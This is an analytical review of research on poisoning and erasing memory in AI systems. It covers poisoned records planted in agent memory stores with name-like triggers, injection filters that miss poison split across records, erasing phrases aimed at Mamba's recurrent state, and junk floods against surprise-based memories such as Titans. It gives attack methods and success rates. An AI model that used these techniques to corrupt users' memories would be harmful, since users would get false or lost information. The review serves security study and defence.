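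MPBench also tested four defences designed for prompt injection. PromptArmor, which has a large language model inspect the input, did best, catching 68 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless texts. PIGuard caught 38 per cent and CommandSans 52 per cent, though CommandSans also flagged 45 per cent of harmless texts. DataFilter flagged 23 per cent of attacks and 53 per cent of harmless texts. PromptArmor caught 84 per cent of attacks with a recognisable command or pattern but only 43 per cent of those disguised as ordinary facts, past tasks or procedures. Retraining or adapting three of the defences for memory poisoning changed their overall detection rates by less than 10 percentage points. A false statement about company policy contains no command for these defences to find, and they cannot check whether it is true.

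### Attacks on selective storage

Mem0's low storage rate suggests that a system is safer if it selects and rewrites what it keeps. *MemPoison* (May 2026) found that this holds for older attacks. It tested A-MEM, LangMem and Mem0, each loaded with 2,000 harmless records. AgentPoison, an older attack, succeeded in 43 to 72 per cent of tests when a store kept every text word for word, compared with 6 to 31 per cent on A-MEM and at most 2 per cent on LangMem or Mem0.

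Selection can disrupt a trigger phrase. The extracting model may drop the phrase as noise or save it separately from the harmful content, so that a later request containing the phrase retrieves only a harmless fragment. It may also reword the phrase so that it matches the request less closely. The attack in *MemPoison* links the trigger and the falsehood in one meaningful statement and makes the trigger look like a proper name, because models tend to keep names unchanged when they rewrite. It succeeded in 77 to 95 per cent of tests on the three selective systems. However, like AgentPoison, it works only if the trigger appears in a later request.

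In the paper's tests on Hermes, where the agent's own model decides what to save, the attack's success rate fell to 12 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 but was 71 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 84 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a separate memory system wrote the memories and Claude only answered from the memories it was given, the attack succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with harmful instructions.

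When a memory system selects what to store, making a message easier to retrieve can make it less likely to be stored. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, ran four existing attacks on four memory systems. Tuning the text to match likely questions cut the average write rate from 59.4 to 47.3 per cent. Rewriting during storage then weakened that match. When the researchers put the original text straight into memory, the system retrieved it in 93.1 per cent of cases, compared with 77.9 per cent when the text was rewritten for storage. Their own attack tunes the text for all the stages at once and raised the end-to-end success rate by 19.1 percentage points over the best earlier method.

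The other *MemPoison*, an unrelated paper from July 2026, used 1,227 cases to test filters that examine each record before saving it. The filters stopped single false records fairly well but often let through poison that was split across several harmless-looking records or lay dormant until a particular event. Without a filter, poison changed the answer in 55 to 67 per cent of cases across ten models, and GPT-5 had the highest rate.

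### With fifty harmless sessions already in memory

Yang and colleagues' single-domain runs began with an empty memory, which helps the attacker. A-MEM writes one note per session and can return five, so from the second to the sixth session of a run it can return every note it has stored. Judging by the lengths of the runs, this was true of 413 of the 709 later tasks (58 per cent). A-MEM's 90 per cent retrieval rate is therefore partly due to a shortage of other notes.

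To test a fuller memory, the researchers first loaded each of the 31 mixed-domain sequences with about 48 ordinary conversations between a user and an assistant, such as one where the user asks for documentaries to watch. This added some 500 messages to each sequence. The right comparison is with the same sequences without this history, because poison was already less effective in those sequences than in single-domain runs.

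| System | Tasks that retrieved the poison, no history | With history | Tasks affected, no history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

The systems stored the poison about as often as before, so most of the drop in the attack's success came at retrieval. When the agent retrieved the poison on A-MEM and Memora, it still acted on it in 11 to 12 per cent of tasks, but it retrieved the poison less often because other records were retrieved instead.

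With the history, Letta went from the worst result to the best. Without it, Letta had still retrieved the poison in more than half of tasks 30 sessions later, while retrieval declined in most of the other systems. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what the background process promotes to the core memory and how it summarises new material. If so, material that reaches the core memory first has an advantage. This is supported by another test, in which the poison arrived halfway through the single-domain runs. Letta's share of affected tasks fell from 46.3 to 6.7 per cent, while Mem0's rose from 21.0 to 25.0 per cent.

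These rates are much lower than those in the single-domain runs and probably closer to what an established user would face. The attack can still do harm, because a run had 22 tasks on average, and in the four systems other than Letta the poison took effect at least once in 13 to 45 per cent of runs. Fifty conversations may be only a few weeks of use, and the benchmark has no results for a history of several years.

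Adding harmless records doesn't help against poison that closely matches the request. The May *MemPoison* paper planted one record and increased the number of harmless ones from 1,000 to 7,000. The system still ranked the planted record first for more than 95 per cent of requests that contained the trigger. This agrees with the similarity example for document collections, in which records matter only if they score above the one the user needs. The poison in MemoryDojo competed on many different tasks, most of them outside its domain, so it often matched them poorly.

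### Whether junk can bury true memories

A retrieval procedure does not distinguish poisoned records from true ones. If fifty harmless conversations can push a false record off the list, then many useless records should be able to do the same to a true one, such as a note about an allergy. This is an inference that MemoryDojo did not test.

The paper's closest measurement is how well the agent recalled the harmless history after a poisoning. At the end of each run, the agent answered a question about one of the old conversations. Poisoning lowered accuracy in A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 but made no significant difference in Letta or Memora. The test used only 31 different questions, and the paper does not establish whether poisoned records displaced the true ones or damaged them in some other way.

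Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested crowding directly in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, using 50 travel-planning cases in which a user's preference had changed. They kept the question and the correct, updated record the same and added other records to memory. The system retrieved three records for each question. Adding harmless records had little effect, and results did not steadily worsen as more were added. Repeating the old history, or adding records with a competing value for the same preference, made the agent much less likely to adopt the update. With keyword search, repeated words and direct conflicts caused most of the interference. With embeddings, the update tended to get lost among records with similar meanings.

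Suppose a traveller now wants aisle seats, but the memory holds eight old notes that mention her window seat. A hundred notes about films would probably do no harm, but all three notes shown to the model could be old ones about the window seat. Even if the new note about aisle seats were included, it would appear beside two that contradict it.

Similar records can also do harm after retrieval. *UTILMEM* (2026) always gave the model the right evidence and added a growing number of irrelevant conversations. Accuracy fell, and fell faster when the added conversations came from the same user and resembled the evidence than when they were about something else. Larger models lost less accuracy. In *MemConflict* (2026), removing similar distractors improved the answers and the ranking of the correct memory.

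The evidence is mixed on whether unrelated text is harmless. *MINTEval* (2026) inserted one to five sentences between the facts of very short artificial stories. Sentences from novels hurt a retrieval-based system more than extra sentences in the style of the stories, because the system retrieved them more often. This may be because real embeddings are uneven and some of the sentences from novels lay close to many questions. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found only small effects of distractors, none of them significant in a pilot-sized test. In its hardest tasks, the correct value was among the retrieved records in 55 cases and the agent acted on it in 30, so a true memory can fail to help even when it is retrieved.

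Unrelated junk seems to be a weak way to bury a true memory in a text store, and near-duplicates on the same subject a much stronger one. An attacker could send near-duplicates on purpose, but a user who repeats an outdated preference for years could produce the same effect. None of these studies simulates a deliberate flood. *InjecMEM* (2026), which plants a false record, limits its attacker to a single interaction to rule out "trivial volume-based attacks".

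### Storage limits and eviction

A buried record is still in the store, and a more specific question may bring it back. Eviction, the removal of records to make room, is worse for the user because it destroys the record. Hermes starts to condense its memory at 2,200 characters, or about 350 words of English. Dash and colleagues point out that outside content affects when an agent reaches such a limit, so an attacker can influence when it summarises and make sure his text is in the context when it does. Junk could help him do this even if none of it ended up in memory.

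Whether true records survive at that point depends on the rule for making room. If the system drops the oldest records first, enough new text of any kind will eventually push out an old allergy note. *EvolvAttack* (2026) shows how quickly such turnover can happen. It describes adding clean entries to an agent's memory to dilute the poison there, but later activity soon displaced them. The poison kept returning because the attacker had also tampered with the model itself.

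If the system instead keeps what seems important, a flood has to look important to do harm. The poison must look important too, but the attacker can word it that way. The May *MemPoison* paper tested this kind of forgetting over 40 rounds of harmless dialogue. From the tenth round to the fortieth, the attack's success rate fell from 95 to 90 per cent, while accuracy on harmless questions fell from 94 to 86 per cent, so forgetting hurt the user at least as much as the attacker.

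Limiting the length of each record has a similar drawback. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) includes a defence that truncates stored notes to 80 characters, which leaves little room for a hostile instruction. It would also cut short a genuine note that needed a second sentence to explain when an instruction applies.

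## Overwriting the running state of a recurrent model

A recurrent model stores what it has read in a single fixed-size set of numbers, which every new token changes. Unlike a text store, it has no separate records to protect, so even text that plants no false memory can destroy information the model stored earlier.

### How the input decides what survives

Each layer of Mamba keeps a state h and updates it at every token t:

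h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t.

Here x_t is the layer's representation of the token. The first term is what remains of the old state, and the second is what the token adds. The layer computes A_t and B_t from the token. It first calculates a positive step size Δ_t for each token. A number in the state with decay rate a then keeps the fraction exp(−aΔ_t) of its value. If a is 1, a step of 0.1 keeps about 90 per cent and a step of 1.2 about 30 per cent. *Mamba* presents this as a way to filter out irrelevant text and hold on to the rest. It also gives whoever writes the text some control over what the model forgets.

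The losses multiply. Six tokens that each keep 30 per cent leave

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007,

or 0.07 per cent of the old state, while six that each keep 90 per cent leave 53 per cent. Ordinary text can do the same more slowly. After 1,000 tokens that each keep 99.9 per cent, 37 per cent of the old state remains, but at 99 per cent per token only 0.004 per cent does. According to *Sessa* (2026), a proposal for a rival design, Mamba preserves old information only if it can hold the step size near zero over a long stretch. A flood of junk could therefore erase a state without any clever wording, if the model failed to recognise the junk as something to ignore.

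A hostile phrase may also distract a transformer, which relies on attention alone, but the transformer still has its entries for the earlier tokens when a later question refers to them.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, worked out how short an erasing phrase can be. Suppose every token in it keeps at most a fraction ρ of the state. After L tokens, the old state's size is at most ρ^L times what it was. It becomes smaller than m, the largest contribution a single token can make, once

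L > log(‖h‖ / m) / (−log ρ),

where ‖h‖ is the size of the old state. If the old state is 100 times as large as m, four tokens are enough at ρ = 0.3, and 44 at ρ = 0.9.

The researchers checked this on Mamba's first layer by searching random tokens for strings that would wipe its state. After the best six-token string, the state was almost the same whether or not the model had processed a paper's abstract beforehand, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. But most of the strings they then tuned against the first layer harmed the model's answers less than ordinary English phrases did, so wiping that layer is clearly not enough to erase the model's memory. The derivation covers one layer at a time, and a full model has dozens, each with its own state and with connections that bypass it.

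### What the phrases did to the answers

To measure forgetting, Le Mercier and colleagues used 120 abstracts from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, recent enough that the models should not have seen them in training. Each abstract had two questions, one whose answer was "true" and one whose answer was "false". In the main test, the model read one abstract, then one of seven short phrases, then six other abstracts, and then the questions about the first one. The phrases were in plain language and borrowed from known prompt injections, such as instructions to disregard earlier text or imitations of the model's own reply. An attacker could write them without access to the model.

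The score rescales accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1:

score = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5).

| Model | Design | Score without a phrase | Score with the seven phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | Recurrent | 0.242 | about 0.09 on average |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | Recurrent | 0.117 | 0.058 to 0.267 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.004 to 0.138 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid, instruction-trained | 1.000 | 0.992 to 1.000 |
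| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid, instruction-trained | 0.892 | 0.683 to 1.000 |

Mamba's score fell by more than half, from 0.242 to 0.09, but it was low to begin with. Those scores correspond to answering 62 per cent and about 55 per cent of the questions correctly, so the phrases led to roughly seven fewer correct answers per 100. With 240 questions per phrase, the standard error of a single score is about 0.06. The average drop of 0.15 is therefore probably real, but many of the differences between phrases could be noise.

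It is less certain that the recurrent design explains the drop. Pythia is the natural comparison because it matches Mamba in size, context window and training data. But Pythia scored near chance even without the phrases, so its score could not have dropped much. Le Mercier and colleagues report that the phrases did not affect three other transformers, SmolLM3-3B and two Llama models. However, these models had further training in following instructions, which may have taught them to answer the user's question regardless of the text in between. A fair test needs a purely recurrent model with similar training and a high score without the phrases, and this study has none.

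### A scoring error and some harmless phrases

One of the seven phrases at first seemed to reduce Mamba's score to zero. In a revised version, Le Mercier and colleagues trace this to their script, which found the start of the reply by counting the characters in the prompt. With this phrase the count was off by one, so the script cut the first letter from every "True" and "False" and marked them all wrong. With the full replies scored, accuracy was 59.7 per cent, against 61.5 per cent without a phrase. The average of 0.09 accounts for this error.

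The error still affects the paper's analysis of where in the model the damage occurs. The researchers measured the size of each layer's output just after the phrase. In layers 28 to 37, larger outputs went with lower scores, and the correlation was −0.97 at layer 29. They conclude that the phrases saturate the state in the first layer and that the middle layers then amplify the disturbance. But the paper's scores reproduce that correlation only if the misread phrase is scored as zero, and that phrase also had the largest output at layer 29. If its score is set to about 0.19 to match the corrected accuracy, the correlation over the eight conditions weakens to about −0.5, which is still worth testing again.

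The researchers also had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, propose new phrases and revise them based on their scores. After they excluded phrases affected by the scoring error, the most damaging phrase on Mamba imitated a reply from the model saying that it had deleted the earlier content. This phrase lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. A version with the opposite meaning, saying that the content was safe and would be kept, still lowered it by 5.4 points. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that most of the effect comes from the format of a fake reply and little from the instruction to forget.

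This fits erasure by contraction, since the arithmetic depends on the step sizes and not on what the words mean. But it also fits the simpler explanation that a model that has just seen what looks like an answer may treat the first exchange as finished and use it less, even if the information is still in the state. One result favours the simpler explanation. Some runs included a reminder, just before the question, to remember the first abstract, identified by its title. With the reminder, Mamba averaged 0.15 on the six correctly scored phrases, compared with 0.08 without it. The score without a phrase rose by less, from 0.242 to 0.275. A reminder cannot restore numbers the model has overwritten, so some of the information had probably survived.

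Mamba-2 differs in that its layers are divided into heads, and a single factor scales the whole state within each head. One token can therefore clear an entire head, but an attacker needs tokens that clear many heads together. The seven original phrases gave mixed results, and some raised the score. Guided search did much better, and 37 of the 95 phrases tested reduced Mamba-2's score to zero. Here too, accuracy started low, typically falling from about 56 per cent to about 46. A remark about the weather, presented as the model's reply, lowered the score to between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on the layout.

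There is little independent confirmation. Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, used access to a small Mamba model's internals to search for text that shrinks the model's state, and reports that accuracy fell by 42 to 53 percentage points on recall, long documents, mathematics and programming. The model must therefore have scored at least 42 per cent on each beforehand, which is hard to believe for mathematics and programming with only 130 million parameters. The result needs replication before it can support the others.

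### What attention layers protect

Most recurrent models that companies deploy are hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with attention layers. According to *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), developers began to add attention because purely recurrent models had difficulty retrieving information from their context. In the paper's small test models, prediction was best when about 8 per cent of the layers used attention. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, suggests that attention layers let the model refer back to earlier tokens, so the state no longer has to hold everything.

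Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off parts of hybrid models. Without attention, an earlier version of Jamba-Mini and two sizes of RecurrentGemma retrieved nothing, so the recurrent layers did not take over retrieval. With only 15 per cent of the attention heads active, retrieval was still nearly perfect.

This explains why Jamba withstood the plain phrases even though seven eighths of its layers are Mamba layers. But a true-or-false question about an abstract is a retrieval task, which Jamba can solve with attention alone, so it could score perfectly even with a badly damaged state. If the recurrent layers carry something else, such as the gist of a long conversation, this benchmark would not detect its loss.

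Nemotron, with 23 Mamba-2 layers and six attention layers, also did well on most phrases. One phrase lowered its accuracy from about 95 to 84 per cent, so the protection is incomplete. Le Mercier and colleagues did not run their guided search on Nemotron, and testing a model on phrases that were not designed for it gives little evidence of what a determined attacker could find.

The researchers did find a string that reduced Jamba's score to zero, using an automated search with access to a model's internals. The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests when it describes this as a collapse under optimised triggers. The string contained a special token that marks the end of a text, and it also reduced the transformer Pythia's score to zero. The researchers doubt that overwriting the state is the whole cause. Jamba may not have collapsed at all. The faulty scoring script removed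 special tokens before counting characters, so a prompt that contained one would throw the count off further. An appendix attributes Mamba's zero with this token to the scoring error. Jamba's collapse is unconfirmed until someone rereads its original replies.

There is somewhat better evidence that such phrases can make a hybrid more likely to obey an injected instruction. On three tasks from an existing benchmark, an injected instruction had a success value of 0.490 on Jamba when used alone and 0.743 when a combination of distracting phrases came before it. The value rose from 0.403 to 0.510 for Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, and fell from 0.272 to 0.165 for Llama-3.3-70B. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) therefore rates hybrids' vulnerability as negligible for the phrases alone and high for the phrases combined with an injected instruction. But prompt injections used these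 phrases against transformers long before anyone proposed that they erase a recurrent state. The three models also differ in size and training, so Jamba may simply be more obedient. Restoring Jamba's earlier state after the phrases, while leaving their text in place, could show whether the increase comes from a change to the state or from obedience to the text.

### If a service saved the state

The damage lasts only as long as the state is kept, so a poisoned document normally affects the rest of that session and nothing afterwards. The user can repair it within the session by supplying the lost text again.

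Some developers now want to keep states for longer. Gopal, Pirbadian and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models*, describe a system from the chip company BrainChip that saves the state after reading a passage and loads it when a related question arrives. Its state takes up 192 kilobytes, and loading it takes about six milliseconds on a small device, where rereading a passage of 512 tokens takes 27 seconds. The system treats the user's past interactions in the same way. Write S(h, text) for the state that results when the model starts from state h and reads a text. For a passage c and a question q,

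S(h₀, c followed by q) = S(S(h₀, c), q).

Apart from rounding, loading the saved state therefore has the same effect as reading the passage again. If the passage contained an erasing phrase, the model resumes with the damage each time, until someone deletes the saved state. A false statement absorbed into the state would persist in the same way, although Le Mercier and colleagues measured only erasure.

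The extent of the damage would depend on how the service divides its memory. Gopal and colleagues save a separate state for each passage or stretch of conversation, so an erasing phrase should damage only the state it was written into. A service that carried one state forward from session to session would be much more exposed, because a single phrase could remove months of history. Junk might also erase that history. If the state kept 99.9 per cent of its contents at each token, only 0.7 per cent of the earlier contents would remain after a session of 5,000 tokens. An allergy mentioned before that session would be almost gone by the end of it, unless the model had learned to hold that part of its state steady.

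A damaged state would also be harder to repair than a false note. The operator could restore an older copy, but would lose everything the user had said since then, unless the service also kept the text and reprocessed it without the hostile part. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) proposes a fixed-size state that persists across interactions. It acknowledges that later input can interfere with what the state holds, and leaves measuring long-term retention to future work.

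## Flooding a memory that stores what surprises it

Mamba's training determines which tokens displace older content. Some newer designs add an explicit rule that an input changes the memory more when the memory predicted it poorly. This saves room because the memory stores less of what it can already reproduce. But random text is also hard to predict, so a flood of it might overwrite the memory's contents with junk.

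*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a design of this kind from Google Research. The design combines attention over a limited stretch of text with a long-term memory. This memory is a small neural network whose weights change as the model reads, which is a form of test-time learning.

### How Titans writes to its memory

For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, two lists of numbers that work roughly like a label and the content filed under it. The memory M takes a key and should return the matching value. Its error is

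loss = ‖M(k) − v‖²,

the squared length of the difference between what M returns and v. The gradient of the loss, written ∇loss, shows how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, so a step in the opposite direction reduces the error. The gradient is zero when the memory already returns v and usually large when the output is far off. Behrouz and colleagues use it as their measure of surprise. At token t, the model first computes a change S_t,

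S_t = η_t S_(t−1) − θ_t ∇loss,

and then applies it to the memory:

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_(t−1) + S_t.

The number θ_t sets how much the current surprise counts, η_t how much of the previous change carries over, and α_t how much of the old memory the model forgets. The model computes all three from the current token, so they act as gates whose values can change with each token. To read from the memory, the model passes a query through M instead of a key, without changing M's weights.

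The carry-over term is called momentum. Behrouz and colleagues added it because the gradient can become very small after several surprising steps, and the memory would then miss important information that follows. Momentum keeps the memory changing for a while after the surprise. If η were constant at 0.9, a figure invented for illustration, the changes caused by one surprising token would add up to ten times the initial step, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Momentum would also prolong the effect of junk. Ten tokens after a burst of random text had ended, the burst would still be changing the weights at 35 per cent of the original rate, unless the model had lowered η when the subject changed.

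Before release, ordinary training adjusts the parts of the model that produce keys, values and gates so that the whole model predicts text well. During use, those parts stay fixed, and the model learns only by changing M.

*Titans* does not state explicitly in its main text whether the memory resets between inputs. Its formulas start from an initial memory M₀, which suggests that each new input starts there too, much as Mamba's state starts from zero. If the memory does reset, a flood can harm only the document or conversation that contains it, unless a service saves the memory for later sessions.

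### Whether junk would get in

Surprise in Titans measures the memory's error in turning a key into the right value, and does not directly measure how likely the text is. The error is large when a key is unlike anything the memory has stored, whether it comes from a random string or a user's new phone number. A large error shows that the input is new but not whether it is worth keeping. A stream of varied junk could therefore produce repeated large errors, each changing weights that also hold earlier facts.

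The model can limit flooding by setting θ close to zero for tokens it identifies as worthless, so that even a large error leads to only a small write. Forgetting can also free room that junk has taken up. In one version of Titans, attention processes each segment of text before anything goes into the memory. Behrouz and colleagues argue that this helps the memory keep only useful information and avoid "memory overflow". Another version writes the input directly to the memory.

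All of these depend on what the model learned in training. Training to predict text teaches the gates to ignore noise only if the training text contains such noise and storing it makes later predictions worse. Behrouz and colleagues trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. Web pages contain many digressions and repeated phrases, so the gates may well have learned to ignore those. The training text probably contained few long runs of random characters. An attacker can also look for junk that the gates let through.

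The forgetting gate may itself be a weakness. Behrouz and colleagues point out that it can clear the entire memory when α approaches 1. If an attacker found tokens that pushed α toward 1, a few of them could do more damage than a long flood, as with the step size in Mamba. Nobody has shown that such tokens exist for Titans.

### A worked example

The following illustration uses a simpler memory than Titans, one for which the loss can be calculated. Suppose M is a table of d × d numbers, M(k) is the product Mk, and every key has length 1. Each write fully corrects the error, with no momentum and no forgetting:

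M′ = M + (v − Mk)kᵀ.

This is the Titans update with θ set to ½, and it makes the memory return exactly v for the key k. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026) uses the same rule but lets the model learn how strong each correction should be.

Now take an item stored earlier under another key, u. The write changes what the memory returns for u by

(k·u)(v − Mk),

where k·u is the cosine similarity of the two keys. The damage is therefore the overlap between the keys multiplied by the error. If the keys are at right angles, the write does nothing to the older item, however surprising the junk was.

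With some overlap, one write leaves a share 1 − (k·u)² of the older item's strength. For random keys in d dimensions, (k·u)² averages 1/d, so after N writes the average share left is

(1 − 1/d)^N.

With d = 64, this is 37 per cent after 64 writes and 4 per cent after 200. The table adds some variations.

| Junk and memory settings (d = 64) | Strength left after 64 writes | After 200 writes |
|---|---|---|
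| Random keys, full correction | 37% | 4% |
| Random keys, one tenth of the correction | 90% | 73% |
| Random keys, full correction, 1% forgetting per write | 19% | 0.6% |
| Keys at right angles to the item's key | 100% | 100% |
| Keys at right angles, 1% forgetting per write | 53% | 13% |

The model may still be able to recover an item at 37 per cent. If the junk's values are random lists of length 1, the memory's answer for u is a mix of the true value and leftover junk. After 64 writes, the true value is almost four times as strong as the junk typically is in the same direction. After 200 writes, it is only about a third as strong as that junk, and the model has little chance of picking it out.

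Reducing each write to a tenth of its strength helps a great deal against a fixed amount of junk, but an attacker can compensate by sending ten times as much. After 2,000 of the weaker writes, 4 per cent of the old item is again all that remains. A gate stops a patient attacker only if it closes almost completely. A larger memory has the same limitation. With d = 1,024, the old item falls to 4 per cent after about 3,200 writes, which is only a few pages of text if every token causes a write.

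The similarity between junk keys and a stored item's key can matter more than the amount of junk. Suppose each junk key has a similarity of 0.5 to the item's key and is otherwise random. Each write then leaves, on average, 75 per cent of what remained of the item, so ten writes leave 6 per cent. It would take about 180 writes with random keys to do the same damage. Junk on the same subject as a stored fact may therefore be far more destructive than gibberish, as it was in text stores. This assumes that texts on similar subjects get similar keys, which seems likely but depends on the model.

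Exact repetition does no further harm in this example, because a junk item produces no error once the memory has stored it. Titans would be slightly less protected. It processes tokens in chunks and measures every error against the memory as it stood when the chunk began, so copies within one chunk would all count as surprising.

Forgetting shrinks everything in the memory, so the old item fades faster, and it fades even if its key is at right angles to the keys of the new items. The example applies forgetting at a constant rate, whereas Titans can vary the rate from token to token. Titans also works best with a memory of two or more layers, which can store more complicated relations than a table can. But the items in such a memory share internal units, so even items with keys at right angles may interfere with each other.

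### Titans among irrelevant text

None of the experiments described here is a flooding attack. The closest evidence on Titans comes from tests of whether a model can retrieve one piece of information from a long irrelevant text. Behrouz and colleagues ran three versions of this test, labelled PK, N and W, on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, about four times the training length. The table gives the accuracy at 16,000 tokens.

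| Model | PK | N | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans, with attention applied before each write | 98.4% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| Titans, with input written directly and attention alongside | 97.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% |
| Titans' memory without attention | 96.2% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| TTT, an earlier test-time learning design | 88.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| DeltaNet, which corrects errors but does not forget | 71.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
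| Mamba-2, which forgets but does not correct errors | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The memory on its own scored lower as the irrelevant text grew. Between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, its score fell by about 20 points from 100 per cent on the N version, and by about 10 points from 90.4 per cent on the W version. The other designs lost much more. A memory that stores what surprises it can evidently process thousands of tokens of irrelevant text and still retain most of the needed information, provided the gates have learned to handle that sort of text.

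It is less clear whether filtering the input through attention protects the memory. The version with the filter did better on W but slightly worse on N than the version that writes its input directly. Both versions did much better than the memory alone on these tests, perhaps because attention also helps the model use what it retrieves.

Behrouz and colleagues also removed parts of the memory one at a time and measured accuracy on a long-context task. The complete memory, without attention, scored 92.7 per cent. It scored 85.6 per cent without forgetting and 87.1 per cent without momentum. A linear memory like the one in the worked example scored 85.3 per cent. Forgetting helped the trained model, although it made things worse for the old item in the example. This is probably because the trained model had learned when to forget, while the example forgot at every step.

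These results come from the designers and from small models, the largest with 760 million parameters. They also report that a small version of Titans beat far larger models, including GPT-4, on a harder test where the answer depends on facts scattered through very long documents. But they had fine-tuned the small model for that benchmark, which may have trained its gates to recognize the benchmark's filler. An attacker's junk would be unfamiliar, and could be on the same subject as the facts he wants to erase.

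Independent evidence is limited. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design because no official code was available and the original paper left several choices open. The memory helped. On a film recommendation task, for instance, a version that used only attention scored 0.34 on a measure of ranking quality, and adding the memory raised this to 0.44.

Di Nepi and colleagues also froze everything except the memory and let it keep learning from news articles. Accuracy barely changed over the first 50 passes through the data, then slowly got worse. They suggest that the frozen parts no longer matched the changing memory, and mention limited capacity and interference as other possible causes. This shows that long exposure to ordinary text can degrade such a memory, but only slightly and after many repetitions. The model initially predicted hidden words correctly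 only about 5 per cent of the time, so the test is weak evidence of how a capable model would handle new junk.

### A cache of the largest errors

Cui uses surprise to decide which tokens to store exactly. The model has a compressed recurrent state, and each layer also has a cache with room for 64 tokens. When the memory returns the wrong value for a token, the model computes the error e and a write strength β between 0 and 1. The cache keeps the 64 tokens with the largest β‖e‖, which measures how much each token changed the state. This is meant to preserve exact copies of the tokens that are hardest to store in the compressed state.

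This works well with ordinary filler. With the cache, a model of 340 million parameters retrieved a single item from 32,000 tokens in 58 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent without it. A cache of the same size that kept the most recent tokens reached 24 per cent, because the item had usually left the cache before the model needed it.

The rule that preserves a distant fact would also preserve junk. A token's score never changes once computed, so a high-scoring token stays in the cache until 64 others score higher. In a cache of recent tokens, by contrast, any later text pushes the junk out. If an attacker filled Cui's cache early in a document with tokens that scored very high, later facts would need even higher scores to get in. A planted falsehood with a high score could also survive in exact form, however much text followed it.

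Both possibilities are inferences from the rule, and Cui tested neither. The attack may be hard to carry out. Each of the model's 24 layers has its own cache and computes its own scores, and a token that surprises one layer may not surprise another. The attacker would also have to get past the write strength β, which the model learned to set.

A comparison of storage rules in a model of 46 million parameters suggests that β, the learned judgement of what to write, matters a lot. The model had to recall a number from near the start of a 4,000-token text. It predicted 55 per cent of the answer's tokens correctly with no cache, 67 per cent with the full β‖e‖ rule, and 22 per cent when the cache ranked tokens by the error alone. Ranking by surprise alone therefore made recall much worse even without an attacker, while multiplying the error by β made the cache useful. However, two rules that did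 not use the error at all also scored below the model without a cache, at 42 and 43 per cent, so any small cache risks storing the wrong tokens.

### Surprise as a rule for training on new text

*EVAF* (Han, 2026) selects the passages that change an adapter partly by surprise. It measures surprise by how badly the language model predicted the passage, as in methods that weight their updates by perplexity. Han adds a score for emotional tone, which comes from a word list or a separate classifier. A passage joins a waiting list only if it is both surprising and emotional enough. Once the list holds four passages, the system briefly trains the adapter on them together with four older ones (replay). A penalty (an anchor) keeps the adapter from moving too far from its starting point.

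Han compared the full system with a version that used surprise alone to decide what to store. When GPT-2 read 210 sentences, the full system trained its adapter 7.8 times on average, and the surprise-only version 19.8 times. One surprise-only run got out of control and trained 49 times. Han reports that on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, storing on surprise alone led to catastrophic forgetting, meaning new training destroyed much of what the model could do before.

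This is weaker evidence against surprise than it first appears. The paper later reports that the forgetting depended partly on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. The surprise-only version also had no anchor, so it differed from the full system in two ways. Another version without an anchor, which trained exactly as often as the full system, also collapsed on TinyLlama, at least in the first run. The missing anchor may therefore explain much of the damage.

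A badly set threshold shows more directly how a flood could work. Han first ran TinyLlama with GPT-2's settings, including a surprise threshold of 6.0. TinyLlama's average surprise was 12.3, so almost every sentence passed, and the model got worse at predicting the text as it went on. The anchor was also tuned for GPT-2, so again the threshold may not be the only cause. Still, a flood of random text could have the same effect by making the input more surprising while the threshold stayed fixed. A developer could recalculate the threshold from recent input, but then a flood would raise it and keep ordinary facts out.

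The second condition should stop random characters, since they have no emotional tone. It would probably do much less against spam or angry comments, which are easy to write in bulk and can satisfy both conditions. Han proposes testing the system on surprising but unemotional decoys in future work.

One of Han's control experiments trained the adapter on random tokens instead of the older passages normally used for replay. This raised GPT-2's surprise at 30 sentences it had not trained on by 24 per cent, whereas the full system lowered it by 16 per cent. Leaving out replay altogether raised it by 34 per cent, so the harm probably came mainly from losing the old passages. All of these figures come from a single run. On TinyLlama, surprise rose by 2 to 8 per cent in every version that trained on the text, including the full system.

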